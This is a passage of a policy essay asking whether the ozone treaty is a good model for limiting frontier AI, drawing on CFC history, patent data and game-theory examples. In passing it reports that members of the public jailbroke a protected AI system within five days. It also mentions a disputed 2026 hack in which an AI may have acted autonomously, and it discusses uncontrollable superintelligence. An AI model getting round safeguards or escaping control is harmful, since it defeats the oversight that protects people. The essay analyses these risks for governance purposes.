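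But CFCs were cheap, so their sales don't show how much depended on them. All 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers that American factories made in 1987 used CFCs. According to *Lessons from Ozone*, industry representatives told Congress that a ban would eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs. The warning was wrong, but lawmakers had to decide before they could know that.

The economic objection is stronger when it is based on what governments expect from AI. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke assumes that even governments willing to sign a treaty would expect unrestricted AI to bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth. Nobody expected that from refrigerants, so a government that limits AI gives up possible future gains as well as current sales.

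### Military power

One objection is that governments are willing to ban only what they don't need to win wars. Armed forces used halons to put out fires and CFC-113 to clean electronics, but a country that kept them gained no lasting advantage over one that gave them up. *What does it take to ban a thing* quotes a Politico article that explains the ban on chemical weapons in a similar way. Gas masks had made poison gas much less effective, and the wind sometimes blew it back over the troops who had released it. One commenter on the post thought governments would be least willing to ban a profitable technology with irreplaceable military uses.

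The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI has no clear line between civilian and military uses. A nuclear power station does not need bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium, so inspectors can treat either as a warning sign. They have no equivalent sign for AI, because the same model might help a company write software and an army plan an attack.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and finds conditions less favourable for AI on most of them, partly because it has no close economic or military substitute. Dasdan illustrates the competitive pressure with the war in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones despite international talks on governing such weapons. But the war is weak evidence about treaties because the two countries were already fighting. Dasdan also scores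 several problems on a "Tragedy Index" and puts transformative AI above climate change and nuclear weapons, but the scores are judgements, and Dasdan calls the index a heuristic.

Dasdan's paper also covers rivals who face the same choice repeatedly, and who can sometimes sustain cooperation by threatening to end it. The earlier example of a government tempted to race shows how this could work. Everyone stopping was worth 10 to that government, racing while the others stopped was worth 12, and everyone racing was worth 4. Suppose that these are values per year, that the others discover a cheat after one year, and that everyone races from then on. If the government values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, keeping its promise is at least as good as cheating when

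10 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 12 + 4*d* / (1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/4. Most governments presumably care about next year more than that, so they would keep the agreement. The ozone treaty was in roughly this position, because a country that broke the rules for a year gained only a year's supply of refrigerant. But if a year's head start in AI gives a permanent lead, the cheat receives 12 every year instead of falling back to 4. Cheating is then better for any value of *d*.

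The objection leaves room for some limits on useful military technologies. Finke's survey of treaties includes the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their missile defences, although each gave up a possible advantage. The agreement lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, but it bound only two countries, and each could watch for large missile sites from space.

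### A molecule is easier to define than a capability

A treaty can't limit something its members can't identify. CFC-11 is the same molecule in every country, and a laboratory can tell whether a cylinder contains it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that many existing regulatory tools date from when the concern was AI built for one task, and still carry assumptions from that time. If a program is built to screen job applicants, a regulator can test how well and how fairly it screens them. A general-purpose model can do that job and thousands of others, including some its developer never considered.

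Finke thinks it may also be possible to limit dangerous capabilities directly. A treaty could ban systems that copy themselves without help, that do a large share of today's intellectual work, or that carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. One obstacle is that nobody has defined such levels in a way that developers couldn't easily get around. Finke therefore sees promise in a limit that is easier to check, such as a compute threshold, combined with agreed conditions for relaxing it.

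One of Finke's examples shows how hard it is to establish even a single property of a model. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. After the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A chemist who finds no CFC-11 in a cylinder can expect that other people who test it will find none either.

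Events in 2026 mostly support this objection. Reason complains that the Sanders bill would cover AI already in use. That is an argument about definitions, and drafters of any treaty based on capabilities would face the same complaint. People also disagree about what kind of thing AI is. In the journal Critical AI, Ellen P. Goodman lists proposals to regulate it like nuclear weapons, consumer products, medicines or pollution, and expects the law to borrow from many precedents without committing to one.

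However, the ozone treaty never defined the danger directly either. It listed particular chemicals, and industry moved to HFCs, which were not on the list and caused a different kind of harm. An imperfect list can still be useful if members keep it up to date, but members of an AI treaty would have to update theirs much more often.

### Nothing else does what frontier AI does

One argument is that governments could ban CFCs because substitutes let people keep their refrigerators. Several readers of *What does it take to ban a thing* thought this made ozone a poor precedent. One said that CFC manufacturers could make a reasonable profit on the replacements, which AI companies could not do. Another asked whether regulators had ever held back a technology that "spits out piles of gold" when no alternative offered most of its value without most of its harm.

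This objection assumes that good substitutes were ready in 1987, but DuPont said in 1988 that substitutes for refrigeration were still at least five years away. The difference in incentives is harder to dismiss. A chemical company that expected to have a better substitute than its rivals could gain from a ban, and the post argues that industries generally oppose bans until they can profit from them. An AI company with better safety methods than its rivals might support strict safety rules for the same reason. In 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common testing standards, which their companies could probably meet, but neither company has a comparable reason to want an end to frontier development.

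One commenter hoped that narrow AI, built for particular tasks, could serve as the substitute. If it provided enough benefits, the commenter thought, people might be content to wait a generation for anything more general. Another agreed with the idea but worried that, because no clear line separates safe, narrow systems from riskier and more profitable general ones, companies would persuade themselves to build the general ones.

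Existing models are probably a better candidate. MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep using them, and a hospital that is happy with its current model does not need a superintelligence. They would suit customers who want a job done well enough, but they would not satisfy a government that fears a rival's stronger model, because that government cares whether it is ahead.

### Scientists could measure the harm from CFCs

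In 1987 scientists could show governments how much ozone was missing over Antarctica, but the worst harm people fear from AI has not happened, and experts disagree about whether it will. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) calls superintelligence "an ambiguous and unproven concept" and says it is uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people the knowledge to make weapons of mass destruction.

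Lesser harms are easier to count. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of which its compilers attributed to people acting maliciously. But these figures are a poor guide to the largest danger. Finke sees two problems with loosening a treaty's limits once incidents stop. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage incidents, and a period without incidents from current models would not show that more powerful ones were safe. With CFCs, by contrast, scientists studied the chlorine already in the stratosphere, and this helped them predict the effect of adding more.

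*Notes from the other existential risk*, a newsletter post by someone who has long worked on climate change, describes how people disagreed about a 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in an incident involving OpenAI. Many saw it as a warning about autonomous AI, while others replied that it was a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off. The post also cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about losing jobs to AI and only 27% about AI escaping human control, the lowest figure for any concern. Governments may therefore feel public pressure to act on AI but little pressure to limit frontier models.

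People who fear superintelligence reply that waiting for a measurement would mean acting too late. Grey and Segerie argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that humanity cannot learn from a catastrophe that ends it, so governments have to act beforehand. This is a good reason not to wait if they are right about the danger, but it does not help a government decide whether they are right. The ozone treaty offers little guidance on that question because its members could already observe the ozone hole.

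### Anyone can copy a released model

Somebody has to manufacture each tonne of CFCs, and anyone who uses up their supply needs more. But once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers the model learns in training), people can copy and share them cheaply. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes a similar contrast between AI and nuclear technology, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure.

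This matters for enforcement because treaties usually still work despite some cheating. When factories in China made CFC-11 illegally, they added a limited amount to the atmosphere, and the harm stopped growing when production stopped. If someone steals or publishes the weights of a dangerous model, closing the laboratory that trained it will not remove the copies.

Commentators in AI Frontiers argue that AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold, as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies have strong incentives to learn to make their own. If open models are good enough for most business and military purposes, governments will not be able to control most uses of AI by controlling the few companies at the frontier.

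The objection is very strong against any plan to take existing models away from people. It is weaker against limits on training new ones, because nobody can copy a model that nobody has trained. Dasdan similarly distinguishes the cost of entering at the frontier, which is still high, from the cost of reproducing earlier results, which is falling. Running a copied model also requires chips, so a thief with only a few could not run it for millions of people. Smuggling alone does not make controls useless. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, and the phase-out still succeeded.

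### The same argument about climate change

People raised several of these objections about climate change long before the subject was AI. In September 2014 the columnist George Monbiot called on politicians to show the same courage on climate change they had shown on ozone in 1987. Hope (2014) replied in *Why we may never get a Montreal protocol for climate change*, published on the website Carbon Brief, that more than courage was missing.

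Hope interviewed two political scientists, Hugh Dyer of Leeds and Hannes Stephan of Stirling. Dyer argued that the ozone problem was narrow, which left less room for scientific uncertainty to enter the negotiations. Stephan pointed out that the United States was the world's dominant power in 1987 and could push other countries to act, whereas the climate talks had at least four major players who disagreed. Climate change also involved much larger sums of money, and no energy source could replace fossil fuels as simply as one chemical replaced another. CEC Houston's *Finding Hope in the Montreal Protocol* (2025) summarises a similar argument by the energy researcher Daniel Cohan, that CFCs were a negligible part of their makers' business, while fossil fuels supply about 80% of the world's energy.

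Putting the two problems side by side shows which objections apply to any large industry and which apply mainly to AI.

| Difference from CFCs | Climate change | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Central to the economy | Yes | Increasingly, and governments expect more |
| No simple substitute | Partly true, and less so each year | Yes |
| Could give one country a decisive military lead | No | Possibly |
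| Hard to define what to limit | No, a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere | Yes |
| Worst harm is disputed | To some extent, but warming is measurable | Yes |
| Copies spread cheaply | No | Yes, once someone releases or steals a model |
| Many separate sources | Yes, billions | No, a handful at the frontier |

Economic size and the lack of substitutes are general objections, because they apply to most things worth a treaty. Military advantage, definition and copying apply mainly to AI. The number of sources favours a treaty on AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* makes this point and suggests that AI might be the more tractable problem because a handful of laboratories and "a dozen or two" states matter, at least for now. But it also says that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, so restraint is harder to argue for with AI.

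Hope's pessimism has held up for carbon dioxide, but not for every greenhouse gas. Two years after the article, the ozone treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which covers HFCs. According to *Lessons from Ozone*, scientists estimated that it could avoid up to 0.4°C of warming by 2100 if countries carried it out in full. Zaelke calls cutting carbon dioxide a marathon and cutting short-lived climate pollutants a sprint. HFCs suited the treaty because they were a small, definable part of a bigger problem, they had a limited number of producers, and replacements were on the way. People who want to copy the treaty for AI could look for a similarly manageable part of the technology instead of trying to cover all of it.

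The substitutes for fossil fuels have also improved since 2014. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. *Notes from the other existential risk* credits this with helping to rule out some of the worst warming scenarios. No treaty forced China to do this. So the lack of a substitute can be temporary, but ending it took decades of investment, and there may not be that much time with AI.

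Even Stephan, who thought optimism based on the ozone treaty might be misplaced, said the treaty took considerable negotiating skill despite the favourable conditions. Dlal's supporters made a similar defence ten years later.

### Few companies and few chip factories

The 2024 replies to the commenter relied mainly on how concentrated the AI industry is, and the figures partly support them. Eighteen companies made most of the world's CFCs, while Scher counted about three factories that make the central component of advanced AI chips. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the computing power needed to build AI models. On these measures, AI is at least as concentrated as the CFC industry was.

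The claim that all the frontier companies are in one country is less secure. Finke cites a 2026 estimate that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so even a short pause would need both governments. That is still far fewer parties than a climate agreement needs.

Concentration makes a treaty easier to police but doesn't make companies want one. DuPont could accept a ban on CFCs because it had other products and expected to sell the replacements, and once it did, much of the industry followed. If DuPont had depended on CFCs for nearly all its income, the same concentration might have produced a small and very determined opposition. AI Frontiers adds that the concentration of chip production is temporary, which is a reason to act early if governments mean to use it.

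### A danger to whoever builds the system

The other reply, from Scher, is that a superintelligence nobody can control would kill its builders too. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is based on the same view. It would deny countries outside the agreement the means to build superintelligence, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".

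If this is true, free-riding is less tempting with AI than it was with ozone. A country that made CFCs shared the damage with everyone else, while one that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would suffer the whole catastrophe.

The military example can include this danger. Suppose that racing while the others stop is worth 12 if the government keeps control of its AI, but −100 if it loses control, and that the chance of losing control is *q*. Stopping along with everyone else is still worth 10. The government should stop when

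12(1 − *q*) − 100*q* < 10,

which means when *q* is above about 1.8%. If it counts a catastrophe as 0 instead of −100, the threshold rises to about 17%. A government could thus have good reason to join a treaty even if it thought that disaster was unlikely.

But this calculation assumes that the others stop. If they carry on, they may cause the catastrophe anyway, and a government that stops alone gains little safety and falls behind. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, so they most need assurance that the others will. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind seemed to be in this position at the World Economic Forum in 2026. According to Finke, both said they favoured a slower pace but doubted an international agreement was feasible.

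Self-interest also restrains only builders who know how close they are to the danger. MIRI's draft says the agreement must be strong enough to stop anyone from creating superintelligence by accident, which a company could do while believing it was building an ordinary commercial model. The reply also does not cover weaker systems that remain under their owners' control. An AI that finds flaws in an enemy's computers or directs a fleet of drones helps the country that has it, so a government could accept Scher's argument about superintelligence and still want the most capable AI short of it.

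## How hard the ozone problem was in 1987

Giving up CFCs proved manageable within a few years of the Montreal Protocol. Critics who call ozone an easy problem usually assume that it already looked manageable when governments signed the treaty. Defenders of the comparison reply that the treaty came first and led companies to find affordable replacements. If governments acted only because substitutes were ready, the ozone case offers little help with frontier AI, which has no substitutes.

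### The order of events

Most of the later dates in the table come from the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) and the New Jersey Institute of Technology's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone |
| 1975 | Large American companies begin to drop CFCs from their spray cans |
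| March 1978 | US agencies ban CFC propellants in spray cans |
| About 1980 | Chemical companies stop their research on substitutes |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole |
| September 1986 | DuPont says it will support a limit on world CFC production |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| October 1987 | An Antarctic expedition finds that chlorine chemicals are the main cause of the hole |
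| Early March 1988 | DuPont's chairman refuses a request from three senators to stop making CFCs |
| Mid-March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere |
| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will stop |

Governments signed the protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. On the day of the signing, a research aircraft flew south from Chile into the hole and measured chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone. C&EN (1988), a chemistry magazine, reported that the compound's concentration rose to about 500 times the normal level while ozone fell sharply. This was strong evidence that CFCs caused the hole, but the delegates in Montreal had to decide without it, while some researchers still blamed air movements.

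Between 1974 and 1987 there was also a long period when pressure to regulate CFCs weakened, and in 1983 a reasonable observer might have thought the ozone problem was going away. In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on uses other than spray cans, and DuPont helped found a trade association to oppose them. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, describes how the pressure then faded. The National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16% to between 2 and 4%, and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation.

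### What shoppers could and could not do

In the 1970s, American shoppers and spray-can makers cut back on CFC aerosols, the easiest use of CFCs to give up. In 1975 the large consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFC propellants, and others followed. As much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business was then at risk. Gill's *Lessons from Montréal*, relying on a history by the chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, reports that by 1977 American demand for aerosol products had fallen 66% from its pre-1974 peak.

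*Lessons from Ozone* denies that consumers did much to solve the ozone problem, saying that millions of people did not read scientific papers and switch to pump-action hairspray. They probably didn't read the papers, but most of the fall in demand for spray cans came before the federal ban of 1978. Solomon therefore has the stronger case that consumers mattered, at least for spray cans.

People could switch from spray deodorant to the roll-ons already in the shops, but they could not easily give up refrigerators. By the mid-1980s, growth in CFC use for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the decline in spray cans. In 1974, most American CFC use was in products people could give up, but that no longer described the problem American negotiators faced in 1987.

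Europe could still easily cut its use of CFCs in aerosols. In 1980 the European Community required a 30% reduction from the 1976 level, but use had already fallen by 28%. European governments could have gone much further at little cost, yet several of them resisted international limits for most of the decade.

### What industry knew about substitutes

Edward Parson, a legal scholar who wrote a history of ozone protection, calls the story that substitutes for CFCs were ready simply erroneous. In his account, which Grist published in full, any competent chemist in 1974 could name a couple of dozen related compounds, the HCFCs and HFCs, that would probably do less harm. Within a few years, company laboratories confirmed that there were possible ways to make them.

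DuPont reported in 1979 that every candidate substitute for CFCs had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much, and would need ten years of research. When the threat of regulation receded, DuPont and its competitors ended their research programmes within a year.

At an EPA workshop in mid-1986, DuPont repeated its 1979 assessment, since it had done no research in the meantime. Most listeners in 1979 had taken the assessment to mean that replacing CFCs would be very hard and might fail. In 1986, with some encouragement from EPA officials and environmental groups, listeners took it to mean that several more years of work and a higher price would probably be enough. Their interpretation changed because they were more willing to pay, not because the technical facts were different.

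Press reports from the time support Parson. In March 1988, six months after the signing, DuPont's main hope for refrigeration was a compound called 134a, which had not yet passed its safety tests. The Los Angeles Times reported that a promising replacement for a CFC solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals partway through a two-year test. That August, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that no substitute matched CFCs for efficiency and durability. DuPont introduced its first HFC refrigerant blends in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*.

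Solomon said much the same on Your Undivided Attention. She called it an "urban myth" that the companies already had an alternative ready, though she thought it helped that other options existed. In an earlier interview, she said of the phase-out that "ultimately, it wasn't that hard" (Drollette, 2023, *Interview with Susan Solomon*). The remarks are compatible because the first is about what companies had when they started and the second is about how things turned out.

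The big producers backed a phase-out before they had found substitutes for refrigeration and air conditioning, the uses people were least able to do without. In a June 2026 essay, Jehn repeats the myth that they backed it only after finding substitutes, which is roughly true of a few other uses. By March 1988 DuPont was selling new blowing agents for foam food packaging and new solvents for cleaning circuits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The next month, 15 makers of foam food containers agreed to convert by the end of the year, according to the paper's *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

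### Patents before and after the treaty

Parson's evidence is historical and doesn't rule out the possibility that companies had hidden their best inventions. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested this with patents. She listed 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and counted the US patents that mentioned each one, sorted by application date. She compared these with patents for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone.

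Before 1987, the average substitute appeared in about 5.4 patents a year, with no upward trend. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison chemicals, an increase of almost 400%. This estimate counts a patent once for each of the molecules it mentions. A second method, which counts each patent only once and uses a different comparison group, gives an increase of about 135%.

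Dugoua found that patenting rose gradually after September 1987, with no jump in the first months. This suggests that companies had not been holding back finished inventions, which they would have rushed to patent once the treaty made them valuable, in case a competitor filed first. Within weeks, DuPont and its American competitor Allied did file a few applications that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some technologies. But most of their activity came from 1989 onwards.

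She also checked whether public opinion could explain the rise in patents. Six of the 14 molecules went into industrial uses that shoppers never see, such as large chillers and precision cleaning, yet patents on almost all of these six rose sharply too. The fall in spray-can sales in the 1970s had not led to more patents on any of the 14. So although consumers could shrink the market for CFCs, they don't seem to have prompted the development of replacements.

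The study is good evidence against the idea that substitutes had been hidden, but weaker evidence that the 1987 treaty alone produced the new ones. Its estimate includes the effects of ratification and of the stricter limits agreed in 1990 and 1992. It also can't separate the treaty's effect from that of the Ozone Trends Panel's report, which came six months later and made further cuts look likely. The rise in patents becomes statistically significant in 1989, after both the treaty and the report.

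Dugoua uses the result to answer an economic theory, associated with Scott Barrett, that countries sign large environmental treaties only when the cuts are cheap enough that they would have made most of them anyway. She accepts that the 1987 cuts were modest but argues that they made later cuts cheaper.

For example, suppose that eliminating each half of the world's CFCs is worth 5 to every country. With 1987 technology, the first half costs a country 2 and the second half costs 12. Governments will agree to the first cut and refuse the second. If companies' research for the first cut lowers the cost of the second from 12 to 4, the same governments will accept it a few years later, even though they care no more about ozone than before.

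According to a chronology from NJIT, the United States proposed a 95% cut in CFCs in December 1986 but retreated to 50% the following April. In 1990, governments agreed to a complete phase-out. The claim that ozone was an easy problem is therefore only partly right. The treaty needed a fairly cheap first step, and countries could take it by recycling CFCs, wasting less of them and eliminating them from the remaining spray cans.

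### What DuPont expected to gain

The critics' best evidence concerns DuPont's motives. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported international limits partly because CFCs had become a poor business. The loss of the spray-can market had left American producers with idle plants, and CFC prices had not risen after inflation in more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face less competition because few companies could make them.

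Customers could afford more expensive substitutes because CFCs made up a small part of the price of the products that contained them. If a $500 refrigerator contained a kilogram of CFCs at $2.60, a substitute at ten times that price would add about $23, or less than 5%, to the price of the refrigerator.

The small number of producers also helped. Solomon has put it at about a dozen and, another time, at perhaps 15, while Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major producers. DuPont could expect to be among the winners, and its rivals could see this. European producers suspected that DuPont had changed its position because of a technical breakthrough.

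Parson traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at the British producer ICI. Maxwell appears to have co-written that article. His 1997 study with Briscoe is more careful. It describes the breakthrough as something the Europeans feared and DuPont's own progress on substitutes as limited.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how willing DuPont was to accept the cuts, which on either account it did not ask for. Parson says that American producers had cautiously accepted something like a freeze in 1986 and were furious when the negotiators moved to a 50% cut. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years but accepted the treaty because it expected American law to be harsher.

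DuPont abruptly reversed its position in March 1988. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, had just told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel, which included a DuPont scientist, then reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere. Older models had predicted losses there only in the long term. Within a week, DuPont's senior managers had accepted a recommendation to end CFC production. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had made its commercial choice two years earlier.

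Producers could also profit from CFCs for a while. The Christian Science Monitor reported an EPA projection that the treaty would bring the five American producers about $7 billion as CFCs became scarce and their price rose. Congress later taxed away some of this.

The view that regulation came first fits this evidence better than critics usually allow. A substitute that cost five times as much had no buyers while CFCs were legal and plentiful. DuPont could expect to profit from one only because governments were about to restrict CFCs, its own older product. The company also overestimated how much it would gain. Electronics manufacturers did not wait for its replacement solvent, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

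### Who resisted and what changed their minds

Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union, all major producers, opposed strict controls. Many developing countries were also reluctant because they wanted to use CFCs in the future. European companies argued that they already had too much capacity and that a ban like the American one would threaten tens of thousands of jobs.

Some of the change came from luck. Britain's presidency of the European Community ended during the negotiations, which left Belgium, Denmark and West Germany, all in favour of controls, to lead for Europe. President Reagan unexpectedly overruled members of his administration who opposed the agreement. He had twice had skin cancer removed, and Dugoua notes that some people think this influenced his decision. If either event had gone the other way, the negotiations might have failed, and people might now think the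 ozone problem was too hard to solve.

Negotiators accommodated other holdouts with specific provisions. The Soviet Union was building new CFC plants under its five-year plan. The treaty let a country add the output of such plants to its 1986 baseline if it finished them by the end of 1990 and kept its consumption below 0.5 kilograms per person. Japan's electronics industry relied on CFC-113, and the single weighted ceiling for all five CFCs let Japan protect that use by cutting other CFCs.

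Large developing countries held out longer. They pointed out that industrialized countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs, and in 1990 they asked for money and technology. They got a fund and a promise of help with technology, but the industrialized countries rejected compulsory licensing of their companies' patents.

Negotiators could make most of these concessions in tonnes or years, and a few extra tonnes for one country did little harm to the ozone layer. This would be harder with AI, because the other members may be unable to let a country finish even one very large training run.

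### Whether rules could produce safer AI

Companies did much of the work on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals only once they expected limits, which gives people who want an AI treaty a good answer to the objection that no substitute exists yet. But chemists already had a short list of molecules, and the remaining questions were whether each one was safe, how to make it cheaply and how to adapt equipment to it. AI researchers have no comparable list of designs that they expect to be both powerful and controllable.

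A rule also has to reward the right kind of research. The limit on CFCs covered only listed chemicals, so a company could avoid it by finding an unlisted one that did less damage to ozone. A limit on training compute would mainly reward more efficient training, whether or not the resulting models were controllable. Such a treaty could prompt as much innovation as Dugoua found and still make the problem worse.

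Governments could instead allow developers to do larger training runs if they show that they can control the result. That would give companies a reason to invest in control, but it requires a test that people trust. DuPont's biologists could tell from sick animals that a solvent had failed, but AI evaluators do not yet have anything as reliable.

Companies would have to believe that a rule was coming and would bind their competitors. Chemical companies dropped their research around 1980, when they no longer expected a rule, and resumed it when they expected one again. DuPont's support for the treaty also depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it. Neither American nor Chinese AI developers have much reason to expect a shared limit at present.

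AI seems closer to the ozone case than critics suggest in one respect, because AI companies would probably be the ones to build safer AI. Solomon told Drollette that chemical companies were always going to be the ones to make whatever replaced CFCs, whereas a coal company is not going to build solar panels. AI companies might therefore profit from a rule that let them keep selling advanced systems if they made them controllable.

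The research would also take time. About four years passed between the signing and DuPont's first HFC refrigerant blends, and CFC production continued under the treaty's ceilings during that time. Solomon suggested on the podcast asking how hard a mistake would be to undo. By that test, a similar wait for safer AI would be acceptable only if developers could not build an uncontrollable system in the meantime.
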